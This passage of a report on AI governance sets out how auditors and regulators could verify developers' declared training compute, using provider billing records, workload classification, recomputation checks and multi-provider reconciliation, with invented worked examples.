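The broader rule is easier to check against a provider's bills, which already include failed runs and recomputation. Under the Forum's rule, an auditor would depend on the developer to identify which jobs it had discarded. But the broader rule requires judgement when research serves several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that there will be grey areas. They propose an itemised report with a justification for each estimate and exemption. This would be useful under either rule, because an auditor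 could calculate the total both ways before treating a gap as suspicious.

### How closely should the estimates agree?

Erben and colleagues report a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, for models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, but the large standard deviation suggests that some pairs differed by more.

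The sample includes only developers that chose to publish their figures, so it is reasonable evidence of how far honest estimates differ, but not of how often the comparison would catch a false one.

Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. That leaves a wide zone between two and ten, in which an auditor needs more information. The consequences depend on how close the model is to the threshold, as these invented cases show for the EU's 10^25 FLOP:

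| Parameter-based estimate | Hardware-based estimate | Gap | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 times | Above the threshold on either estimate |
| 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.44 × 10^25 | 2 times | Both may be honest, but the model's status is unclear |
| 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 times | The developer should explain the difference |
| 2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 12 times | Implausible unless the developer made an obvious error |

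Averaging the two estimates does not reliably settle the unclear case. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, which would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below it.

The Commission's 30% accuracy requirement is much stricter than the tenfold test. Two estimates of the same quantity that are both within 30% of the true figure can differ by a factor of at most 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7). A twofold gap therefore means that at least one estimate is outside the margin or that the two cover different work. A regulator that acted only on tenfold gaps would overlook a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the estimate from its hardware records was 8 × 10^25.

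An auditor could add a third estimate based on energy use, which developers must already document under the AI Act. The auditor could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though a more efficient training method could have the same effect. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer that falsified all its figures consistently would pass a check that only compares those figures with each other, so the auditor also needs some evidence from outside the company.

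### What a compute provider's records can establish

The compute provider is the most obvious source. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and conducted six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already keep much of what an auditor would need:

| Type of record | Examples | What it can help establish | Do providers keep it? |
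|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chips requested, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes |
| Network and power | Traffic between machines, electricity use | Which machines worked together and roughly how hard | Yes |
| Chip-level | Activity of processing cores, memory traffic | Operations performed and the type of work | Some do |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | The model's design and the data used | No, to protect customers |

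Billing records are the most secure but least specific evidence. A customer would struggle to change them without the provider's help. An auditor can use them to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, based on the chips' peak rate, how long the customer had them and an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget instead uses measurements taken from the hardware while it was running.

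The theoretical and measured budgets can differ a great deal. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the theoretical budget is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold. If chip-level records show that average utilisation was 25%, perhaps because the chips stood idle between jobs, the measured budget is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

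Only the peak figure is a true ceiling. If the chips had run at 50%, the customer would have used 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the theoretical budget. The measured budget is more accurate, but it is still only an upper limit on any one training run, since some of the operations may belong to other work.

Compute is harder to measure without access to the chips' counters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and they see no simple way to infer a chip's rate of computation from external readings. Power consumption does not rise in proportion to the work done, so an electricity meter needs calibration for the particular chip and type of job.

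The counters are less trustworthy when the developer runs its own data centre, because the developer's software reads them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory tests that do not rely on these counters. The tests give statistical signs that a chip is busy, but they do not count its operations.

Even honest records may lack the details that an auditor wants. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to choose hardware for serving models, examined 500,000 jobs in the scheduling database of a shared cluster. The database recorded utilisation and how each job ended, but not the model, the numerical precision or the number of tokens per second. The researchers could link only 903 jobs to vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Because of privacy concerns, they did not search the users' job scripts, which might have revealed more.

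### Telling training from other work

Workload classification is meant to fill part of this gap by inferring the type of job from technical records. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first list the hardware configurations large enough to train a leading model. It would then collect records of known jobs on each configuration and use them to set rules or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they were doing, the classifier would check their declarations, and staff would investigate uncertain cases.

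In 2022, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish ten model architectures, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy, but the task did not include separating training from inference. Heim and colleagues doubted that the result would carry over to commercial data centres, where software and hardware vary more. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

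The best evidence from large clusters concerns a narrower task, which is finding out which chips are working on the same training job. Jiang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, built a system that does this using records of traffic between machines, which network switches can collect without access to the customer's code. Chips in one job exchange data with each other but not with chips in other jobs, so the system groups chips that communicate. It then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches.

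The researchers demonstrate the procedure on training clusters with 2,880 chips and report 100% accuracy in identifying jobs from one minute of traffic. Each training step ends with a burst of traffic as the chips combine their results. The system uses these bursts to reconstruct when each step took place, with an error below 0.3%. Engineers have used it on a commercial-scale platform since October 2024 to diagnose slow jobs.

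The system would give an auditor the number of chips in a run and the time they spent on it, which are two of the four quantities in the hardware-based estimate. But the platform is meant for training, and the researchers did not test whether the system could distinguish training from inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did test that distinction, though on a single Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of rapid changes in the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on the language models used in each test. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters.

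The method does not depend on the operator's software because the auditor would own the probe, but it requires physical access to the chips. The models tested were small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and the researchers arranged the training jobs so that every recording included a complete update. A large distributed run may go longer than five seconds between updates, so an auditor might need longer recordings.

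Gargiulo and Kulp also cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that reliably detected training from a chip's own counters, read once a second, when the operator was not trying to hide it. Disguising the training made it harder to detect in both studies, but in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests the disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The error rate for a whole training run may differ from the 3% rate for one chip. If an auditor knew which chips belonged to a job and took readings from many of them, random errors would tend to cancel out, but errors caused by an unusual type of job would remain because they would affect every chip in it. Neither research team tested combining readings in this way.

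Classification may also become less useful as training changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge. A classifier could already label much of reinforcement learning as inference because, like synthetic data generation, it consists largely of a model producing answers.

### Repeating part of the work

An auditor could check a declaration more directly by repeating some of the training. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and check whether the result matches the later one.

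An auditor can reduce the compute needed for a check by repeating only a random sample of the run. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and 5% of them are false, an auditor who repeats 50 chosen at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one false interval. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating 50 intervals would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly two weeks on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

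An exact match may be impossible even if the developer is honest, because results can depend on the type of chip and on small random variations in how it operates. The verifier would have to control these variations or know how large they normally are. In some experiments the variations were small compared with the signs of cheating, but Baker and colleagues note that these methods have had only limited testing. The verifier would also need a secure cluster that both sides trust, since the checkpoints, code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

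Repeating the work helps confirm how a developer produced a model, but it does not by itself prove how much compute was used, since the declared code might include operations that the developer's chips never performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes counting the operations as they happen. A secure processor alongside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. A verifier could then trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the FLOP behind the finished model. The design is at an early stage, and it would have to track the origin of each result closely enough to avoid counting the same operations twice.

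## How are declarations from several providers reconciled into one total?

An auditor who checks a single declaration cannot tell whether a developer has left out a supplier, or whether two suppliers have reported the same chips. To find either error, the auditor has to reconcile the declarations by matching them and explaining the differences. No law sets out how to do this for AI compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that rules based on compute thresholds have lacked an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

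The closest thing to a procedure comes from two sources. In Avellar and Grunewald's provisioning audit, each provider would calculate how much compute it supplied to each customer. Companies that buy from several clouds have developed rules for combining their bills, and many of these rules suit the later steps of reconciliation.

### The provisioning audit

The audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose has four steps:

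1. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to a unique identifier for each customer. It adds readings of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. It calculates how many FLOP each customer used.
3. It adds up all of the customer's jobs and compares the sum with the accelerator-hours on its bills.
4. Twice a year, it reports the total for each customer to BIS or an accredited auditor, with billing and utilisation records in support.

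Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel and of medium effectiveness. By "novel" they mean that nobody uses it to verify export controls yet, although existing legal frameworks or technology would support it. They consider it relatively invasive, so they suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of accelerator-hours in a quarter.

The provider carries out all four steps itself, so this is closer to a documented self-report than to an audit. The comparison in the third step would expose a job that the provider had billed but left out of its FLOP total. To find capacity missing from both the job records and the bills, someone outside the company would have to compare the records with the chips in the building.

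Avellar and Grunewald had in mind a possible future limit on the FLOP a provider could supply. When they wrote, US export controls did not directly regulate access to cloud computing. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 limits aggregate TPP instead of FLOP. A half-yearly FLOP total cannot show whether a customer had access to more than 12 million TPP on a particular day, but dated allocation logs from the first step could.

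The four steps end with a separate total from each provider. An authority that wanted the total for one model would have to continue:

| Step | Error it prevents | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Missing an account in a subsidiary's name | Registration numbers and ownership records |
| Convert units | Adding hours on different chips as if they were equal | Chip type, numerical precision, measured utilisation |
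| Align periods | Counting work from outside the run, or counting it in two periods | Dated usage records, start and end of the run |
| Remove resold capacity | Counting the same chips twice | Wholesale contracts, name of the company running the chips |
| Assign compute to a model | Counting work done for users or for other models | Job logs, workload classification |
| Compare with the developer's figure | Comparing totals that cover different work | The developer's itemised calculation |
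| Investigate the residual | Dismissing undeclared work as measurement error | Original logs, invoices and contracts |

### Matching customers and units

A developer may rent from one provider in its own name and from another through a subsidiary. Heim and colleagues found that providers already hold customers' names, addresses, tax identifiers and bank details, but that customers could falsify much of this. They think providers could afford checks like the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, because few customers are large enough to train a leading model. These checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

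For high-risk chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters record registration numbers, parent companies, beneficial owners and each shareholder's percentage stake. The same details would let an auditor group accounts by ultimate parent. Automated screening services can do much of this, but they may miss a well-hidden owner if their corporate data is incomplete or out of date.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, data centres may also lack the contractual right to the information about their customers' customers that the November rule requires, and companies may have to amend existing contracts. A reporting scheme that asked providers to name the end user would face the same difficulty.

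An auditor would need a list of a developer's contractors to find the compute they use on its behalf, because ownership records don't identify contractors. *Thomson* (2026) describes how a developer adapted existing models for legal and research work using 200 billion tokens of training data, about a third of it synthetic, that it prepared with another company, DatologyAI. If a partner generates synthetic data through its own cloud account, the compute contributes to the developer's model but appears under the partner's name.

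Once the auditor has found the accounts, the hours need a common unit. A single assumed utilisation rate can badly distort the result, as the figures in *EngGPT2* (2026) show. The developers of this language model measured utilisation of 21% in pre-training, 14% in training on long texts and about 8% in the later stages. Pre-training took roughly 235,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP at the measured rate. At an assumed 40%, the same hours would come to 1.06 × 10^23. That is above the Commission's 10^23 FLOP marker for general-purpose models, whereas the developers' own total for all stages was 5.7 × 10^22. (They classed the model as general-purpose anyway.)

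An auditor can more safely compare providers by collecting accelerator-hours, chip types and measured utilisation from each one and converting them all to FLOP by the same method. FLOP totals that rest on different assumptions are much harder to compare.

### Dates and duplicates

A charge can fall in a different billing period from the usage it covers, so an auditor who sorts records by billing period may place compute in the wrong month. FOCUS, a standard format for cloud bills from an industry body called the FinOps Foundation, records both the billing period and the date of use. In one case in the Foundation's *8.6 Examples*, a provider closes its May 2025 accounts, then discovers more May usage on 5 July. The provider adds the charge to a later billing period, such as June, but keeps May as the date of use.

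How precisely an auditor can apply a cut-off depends on the type of contract. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill for on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, but for reserved machines in days or months. The bill for a reserved cluster may show only that the customer had it throughout March, so the auditor needs the job logs to learn that a training run ended on 12 March.

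The law also has to define when compute stops counting toward a model's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's recital on this, which covers work to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". An auditor applying the Act would therefore need the release date as well as the date pre-training ended, because fine-tuning between the two counts. The revoked US executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

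Chips are counted twice when a wholesaler and a reseller both report them. FOCUS has a rule against similar double counting in billing data. When a company merges several sets of billing data, charges from any entity that did not originate the cost and usage data have an effective cost of zero (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026, *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*). An authority could adapt this rule to compute by counting only the hours reported by the company that runs the chips.

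The same version of the standard deals with duplicates within one provider's records. If a customer buys a block of capacity in advance, the bill may list both the block and the usage drawn from it. FOCUS moves the recognised cost from the block to the usage, so it isn't counted twice. Hours need similar treatment, especially where a developer has agreed to large minimum purchases.

To apply either rule, the auditor must know who runs the chips. FOCUS has separate fields for the companies that sell a service, issue the invoice, host the service and produce the data. The FinOps Foundation's *8.10 Examples* includes a reseller that does not disclose its host, so the reseller's own name goes in the host field. Its records then look like those of a provider with its own hardware. To find the duplicate, an auditor would have to ask large cloud companies which of their customers are resellers.

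An auditor can also subtract too many hours. If the wholesaler lists its hours under the reseller's name, only the reseller's report attributes them to the developer. The developer's total then contains no duplicates, and subtracting the resold hours would remove them from it entirely. An authority would have to tell all providers whether to report direct customers or end users before it could apply a common rule.

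### Which model used the compute?

The auditor doesn't need to examine a customer's jobs if the customer's total is below the threshold even at the highest plausible utilisation, because no model trained on the machines in that total can have crossed it.

For larger customers, the auditor has to divide the total, and the result depends heavily on which work is counted. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an unusually complete breakdown of the compute used for SYNTH, a body of synthetic training data. It covers every related job on the researchers' cluster, 16,044 H100 hours in all. Producing the final data took 6,145 hours, or 38%, and the rest was exploratory. About two thirds of the total was inference, which a provider might mistake for service to users.

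Even this breakdown omits some compute. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to create training examples for their smaller models, and those calls ran on Google's machines. Google would have recorded the calls as model usage, in tokens, but they would not appear in any count of the cluster's hours.

Reinforcement learning can similarly spread the work for one model across providers. Thomson's developers had other language models score many of its answers, and designed the system so that answering, scoring and training could run at the same time on separate hardware. If a different provider hosted the scoring, that provider's records would show only inference. Heim and colleagues suggest that records of data entering and leaving a cluster could help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run.

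Coarse reports make this step much harder. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) describes the same problem with emissions. Cloud providers meter their customers' usage in detail but report emissions each month under a few broad categories, so customers must divide the figures among their workloads by rules of thumb that they cannot check against the reports. An auditor given a half-yearly FLOP total for each customer would have to divide it in the same way, unless the provider also supplied dated records of individual jobs.

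### An invented example with three providers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer declares that it trained a model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the legal threshold is 10^26. Providers A, B and C report supplying the developer with 40, 25 and 12 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, each hour comes to about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so the three reports add up to 1.10 × 10^26. On these figures, the developer has crossed the threshold and understated its compute.

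The auditor then finds three problems. Provider C rented 5 million of its hours from Provider A, and both companies reported them as supplied to the developer. Provider B used a late cut-off, so its total includes 4 million hours from after the training run ended. And the developer says it used 10% of the remaining hours to serve models.

| Correction | Hours removed | Hours left | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
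|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77 million | 1.10 × 10^26 |
| Reported by both A and C | 5 million | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| After the end of the run | 4 million | 68 million | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Used to serve models | 6.8 million | 61.2 million | 8.7 × 10^25 |

The final total is 3% below the developer's figure, a gap of about 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Every correction is larger than this gap. The smallest, for the late cut-off, removes nearly 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and takes the total from above the threshold to below it. An error in any one correction could therefore be larger than the gap the auditor is trying to explain.

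The total also depends on utilisation. If the auditor knows only that it was between 35% and 45%, the range is 7.6 to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the threshold. That conclusion relies on the developer's claim about serving:

| Share of hours used for serving | 35% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 8.1 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.035 × 10^26 |
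| None | 8.5 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 1.09 × 10^26 |

If only 5% of the hours went to serving, the top of the range crosses the threshold. At 45% utilisation, the serving share must be at least 8.2% for the model to stay below the threshold, so an error of two percentage points could change the outcome.

The auditor can check the resold hours against the contract between Providers A and C. The other two corrections depend on when the run ended and how much of the hardware served models, and the developer is the obvious source for both facts. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would benefit from giving an earlier end date or a larger serving share, so the auditor should look for independent evidence of both, such as network traffic between the chips.

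It makes sense to measure utilisation first. If it was below about 41%, all 68 million hours come to less than 10^26 FLOP, and the serving share doesn't affect the outcome. The providers may be able to measure utilisation from their own equipment, whereas finding the serving share could require a long examination of the developer's jobs.

In the example, the corrections do not overlap. In practice, some of the resold hours might also fall after the end of the run, and an auditor who subtracted both totals would remove those hours twice. The auditor can avoid this by working from individual records.

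### Investigating the residual

The residual in the example is negative because the developer's figure, at 40% utilisation, implies about 63.2 million hours of training, 2 million more than the providers' records support. Actual utilisation of 41.3% would explain the difference, as would a supplier missing from the auditor's list or chips that the developer owns. The auditor might also have removed too many hours for the late cut-off, since restoring half of the 4 million removed would bring the total to 9.0 × 10^25. Because several explanations lead to the same number, a close match does not show that each correction was right.

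A positive residual, which means providers supplied more compute than the developer has explained, is more worrying than a negative one. Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as confirming that declared uses explain a high fraction of the compute, and ideally all of it. A fraction below 100% can be enough. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre operator can demonstrate compliance by showing that the unexplained compute is too little for a violation.

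How large a residual of unexplained hours an auditor can accept depends on the rule. On the chips in the example, 5 million unexplained hours at 40% utilisation come to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far too little for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but 71% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An auditor checking compliance with the EU rule would need a much smaller residual, or would have to be sure that the unexplained hours were not used for a model already close to the threshold.

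*The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026), a paper on AI bills, offers a way to break a residual into its causes. It compares what providers charge a company with the company's own priced record of every model call. The difference has four parts: prices that differ from those expected, usage near the end of a period that falls into the next bill, unused prepaid capacity, and usage missing from the company's record.

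Acharya tested the method in a simulation with 109,792 model calls, priced under four products from three providers. In the test bills, Acharya moved half of the usage in the last six hours of a period to the next period, left 15% of a prepaid block idle, overpriced one product by 3%, and omitted 2% of another product's usage. Acharya also added unrecorded usage equal to between 0 and 8% of the recorded amount. After removing the effects of price, timing and idle capacity, the method estimated the unrecorded usage to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill. It also identified the overpriced product without wrongly flagging any other, and the omitted usage appeared as a negative residual.

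An auditor could use a similar breakdown for compute, with errors in utilisation replacing errors in price. It would help to calculate the residual separately for each provider and period, because one provider's overstatement can cancel another's omission in the total.

The simulation is weak evidence that the method would work for verification, however. Acharya generated the data and chose the errors, and the method had the correct price list and the contract. The simulated company also wants to find its own stray spending, whereas a developer hiding a training run would try to make it look innocent. The method subtracts idle capacity before it estimates unrecorded use, so a developer could hide a run by passing it off as idle time. An auditor would need power readings or chip-level records to confirm that the machines had been idle.

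### Late, missing and corrected reports

An authority that needs a total before every report has arrived can publish a provisional one, but it should not treat a missing report as zero. If Provider C's report were late in the example, the 5 million resold hours would no longer be duplicates, because only Provider A's report would include them. After the corrections for the cut-off and for serving, the first two reports would give 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

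The authority could then use contracts to estimate how much might be missing. If Provider C had agreed to supply at most 15 million hours, including the 5 million from Provider A, its missing report could add at most 10 million hours. If the authority again allowed 10% for serving, the provisional total would be between 7.8 and 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At 45%, the upper end would be 1.02 × 10^26, so the authority could not yet conclude that the model was below the threshold.

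An authority could keep its total provisional until every provider has closed the billing period. Under FOCUS, a billing period closes once the companies concerned have issued all the invoices they expect to issue for it, according to the FinOps Foundation's *8.13 Invoice and Billing Period Handling*. Corrections can still arrive after that, so the authority would also need to record which version of each report it used.

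FOCUS recognises three ways to deliver a correction. If a provider first reported 12 million hours and later reduced the figure to 11 million, they would look like this:

| Style | Entries in the data | What an auditor can see later |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 11 million | Only the new figure, unless someone kept the old file |
| Delta | 12 million, −1 million | The original figure and the change |
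| Ledger | 12 million, −12 million, 11 million | The original, its reversal and the corrected entry |

The ledger style produces the most data, but it is the best choice for verification because it keeps the full history. An auditor may want to know, for instance, why a provider reduced a customer's hours shortly after the developer filed its own declaration.

Some corrections only move usage from one account to another. If a provider transferred 3 million hours from a developer's account to another customer's, the developer's total would fall but the provider's total would stay the same, so a check of the provider's overall capacity would not detect the change. The auditor could find the transfer from the reversal in the ledger and ask both customers about it.

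A long training run can also exceed the threshold in the example without either of two half-yearly reports showing it. If a run used 40 million accelerator-hours before the end of December and another 40 million afterwards, each report would show 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but the run's total would be 1.14 × 10^26. Each report would therefore have to carry forward the run's total from earlier periods, and a correction to the first report would change the figure carried into the second.

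Providers keep their records by customer, so the developer would have to give each run an identifier, and all of its providers would have to use it. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers record how fast a customer could compute, since a high rate can indicate a very large run before any provider's total reaches the threshold.

### Errors that all the reports share

Reconciliation finds disagreements between declarations, so it can miss an error that every provider makes. If all three providers in the example assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 45%, each would understate its total by 11%. Their reports would still be consistent, and the reconciled total would be 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.8 × 10^25. If they all used the chip's 16-bit rate for a run in 8-bit arithmetic, the true total could be about twice the reported one.

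Recomputation can cause a shared error in the other direction. If all three providers took their figures from the chips' counters, their reports would agree with each other but appear to contradict the report of a developer that had left recomputation out, even though everyone had counted correctly.

Common reporting rules would make providers' declarations comparable, but could also introduce the same error into several of them. Existing guidance on cloud emissions largely lets each provider choose several reporting boundaries and decide how to divide shared infrastructure. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* therefore calls for a standard that would make the reports comparable. If a similar standard for compute included a default utilisation rate that was too low, every provider that relied on it would understate its total. Providers should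 therefore state whether they measured or assumed utilisation, and report the underlying hours so that an auditor can recalculate the total. The parameter-based estimate would provide a further check.

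## How can missing declarations and divided training runs be detected?

Reconciliation compares the declarations an authority has received, so it cannot reveal a training run that nobody declared. To look for one, the authority has to calculate how much work all the chips at a site, or in a company's whole fleet, could have done during the period, and subtract the declared work that it has verified. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, no such run took place on those chips.

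The calculation depends on how many chips there are and how much of their capacity the declared work used, both of which are hard to find out. It can also fail when a developer splits one run across several companies, because each company's residual may look harmless on its own.

### Accounting for a whole site

Suppose a site's 6,500 H100s run continuously for 90 days, or 14.0 million accelerator-hours. The operator declares one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would fill all of those hours at 40% utilisation. The auditor has verified the FLOP figure but does not know the utilisation. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to work out how much of the site's capacity the run explains, using sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters:

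| Method | Total for the site | What the declared run explains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Accelerator-hours | Declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best plausible utilisation) | Leaves an honest but inefficient operator with unexplained hours |
| Estimate operations | Operations inferred from power use and other readings | Declared FLOP × an allowance for recomputation | Power use gives only a rough count, and the allowance may be wrong |
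| Match physical patterns | Accelerator-hours | Hours in which power use or network traffic fits the declared work | Other work may produce the same pattern |

In the first method, the auditor assumes that the operator used the chips as efficiently as anyone plausibly could, because an operator could otherwise hide a run by claiming to be inefficient. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for only 11.2 million hours and leaves 2.8 million unexplained. The chips could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, which is half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor can still rule out a separate run above the threshold at this site.

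If the site and its declared run were both three times as large, the residual would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could then no longer rule out a hidden run, even though the operator had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the error by basing the assumed utilisation on similar jobs and clusters, or by helping the operator to work more efficiently. They still think that accounting with external sensors best suits rules that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared use.

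Recomputation complicates the second method. In the earlier example, the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared at 10^25. An auditor who made no allowance for recomputation would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, even though the operator had declared the run honestly. A 50% allowance would account for the difference, but it would also hide the activity of an operator that had avoided recomputation and used the 5 × 10^24 FLOP for something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as a possible loophole.

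Baker and colleagues propose setting a limit in advance on how far the chips' operations may exceed the declared ones. The strictest limit, which permits no recomputation, would close the gap but make training considerably less efficient. It would have little effect on efficiency at sites that only serve models, because serving does not normally involve recomputation. For training, the auditor could allow some recomputation and repeat a sample of the declared job to see how much its code performs.

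For the third method, the auditor has to know what outside measurements of the declared work should look like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors briefly see an operator's code while they record the chips' power use. They would then monitor only power use, and ask to see the code again if the readings moved too far from this baseline. The operator would reveal less than under permanent code access, but inspectors would need to return whenever its software changed substantially.

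The same work describes a way to exclude chips from the residual without knowing what they did. An operator would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in large training runs. The auditor would not need to count operations, so recomputation would not matter. However, the limits might prevent the operator from serving images or video, and they would become less reliable if developers learned to train with less communication.

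### Knowing which chips exist

These methods cover only the chips that the auditor knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared use of known clusters and the existence of hidden clusters as separate problems. To detect hidden clusters, they propose that a verifier check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

Inspectors could look for missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample of those registered. At 40% utilisation, about 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If that many of one million registered chips were missing, a sample of 920 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Performing 10^26 FLOP in the same period would take about 32,500 chips, and a sample of 91 would give the same chance of detection. This assumes that the register lists every chip and that inspectors can tell one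 chip from another. They would also need reliable records of scrapped chips to distinguish ordinary failures from diversions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, but only a few companies make the chips, so a verifier can record them where they are made. Chips that companies sold before any register existed are harder to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The monthly reports that US exporters now file would help with new shipments, but they cover only certain sites in five countries.

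The authority then has to add up the compute that remains unexplained across all sites. If ten sites each had 2 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, no single site could have hosted a run above the EU threshold, but together they could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A small amount of undeclared work at known sites could also be combined with a small hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this case, such as halving the amount that each check may leave unexplained. They also point out that a scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check, because a developer who wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected.

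### Why providers should report rates as well as totals

Compute structuring takes its name from finance, where customers split a large payment into smaller ones so that their bank does not report it. A developer might hide a training run by splitting it over time, splitting it among accounts or companies working at the same time, or disguising it as another kind of work. Heim and colleagues think that a provider could fairly easily detect a run split among its own data centres, since it can see all of them. If the run is split among several providers, no single provider can see all of it.

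The rates of computation that Heim and colleagues want providers to record would make division over time easier to notice. Consider two customers with the same total:

| Customer | H100s | Days of use | Total at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 20 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 146 days |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The two would look alike in a report that gave only totals. The rate shows that Customer A was using compute fast enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in five months, so an authority has reason to ask where the work continued after the 20 days. The customer may have a good explanation, such as a short project or a surge in users.

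When a customer uses several providers at once, each provider sees only part of the rate and part of the total. Rates are therefore less revealing unless someone adds them together.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would itself discourage structuring. They expect each new generation of leading models to need roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models need, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of a next-generation run below it, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips.

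This argument is strongest for the largest models, because a developer would need more providers the further a training run exceeds the threshold. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about a hundred providers to divide a run of 10^27 FLOP in this way and about ten for 10^26. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would need only two, so a model slightly above the threshold would be much easier to conceal.

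### A procedure for finding divided runs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a procedure that combines totals, rates and data traffic. It rests on five assumptions, which do not all hold equally well:

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | Uncertain, and discussed below |
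| Providers can record the size, duration and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's code | Providers already keep most of these records, and some keep chip-level data |
| Providers know who their customers are | Providers hold identity details, but customers can falsify many of them |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using common customer identifiers | No authority is publicly known to run such a scheme |
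| A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months | Plausible, since a typical run takes about 100 days |

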